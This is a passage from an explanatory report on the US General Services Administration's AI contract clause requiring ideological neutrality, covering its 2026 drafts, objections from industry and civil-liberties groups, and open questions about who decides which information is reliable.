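The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. It published a draft in March 2026 and, after strong objections from industry, a revised version in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). An industry coalition replied that contractors can't generally guarantee a model's neutrality (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, and its allies objected that the draft referred to "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" without explaining how to measure them.

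The clause that became mandatory on October 19 drops the list of principles. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But they must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but warns that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the developer.

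An AI grader could apply any of these versions consistently, but the same answer might pass under one and fail under another. The budget office's memo expires after two years unless the office extends it, so a later administration could write a different standard. Each time the rules changed, developers who train on them would have to either retrain the model or adjust only the instructions given to the government's version.

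The order's two principles can also conflict on contested facts, because someone who rejects a true finding may call a plain statement of it ideological. Under the memo, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but the memo doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable.
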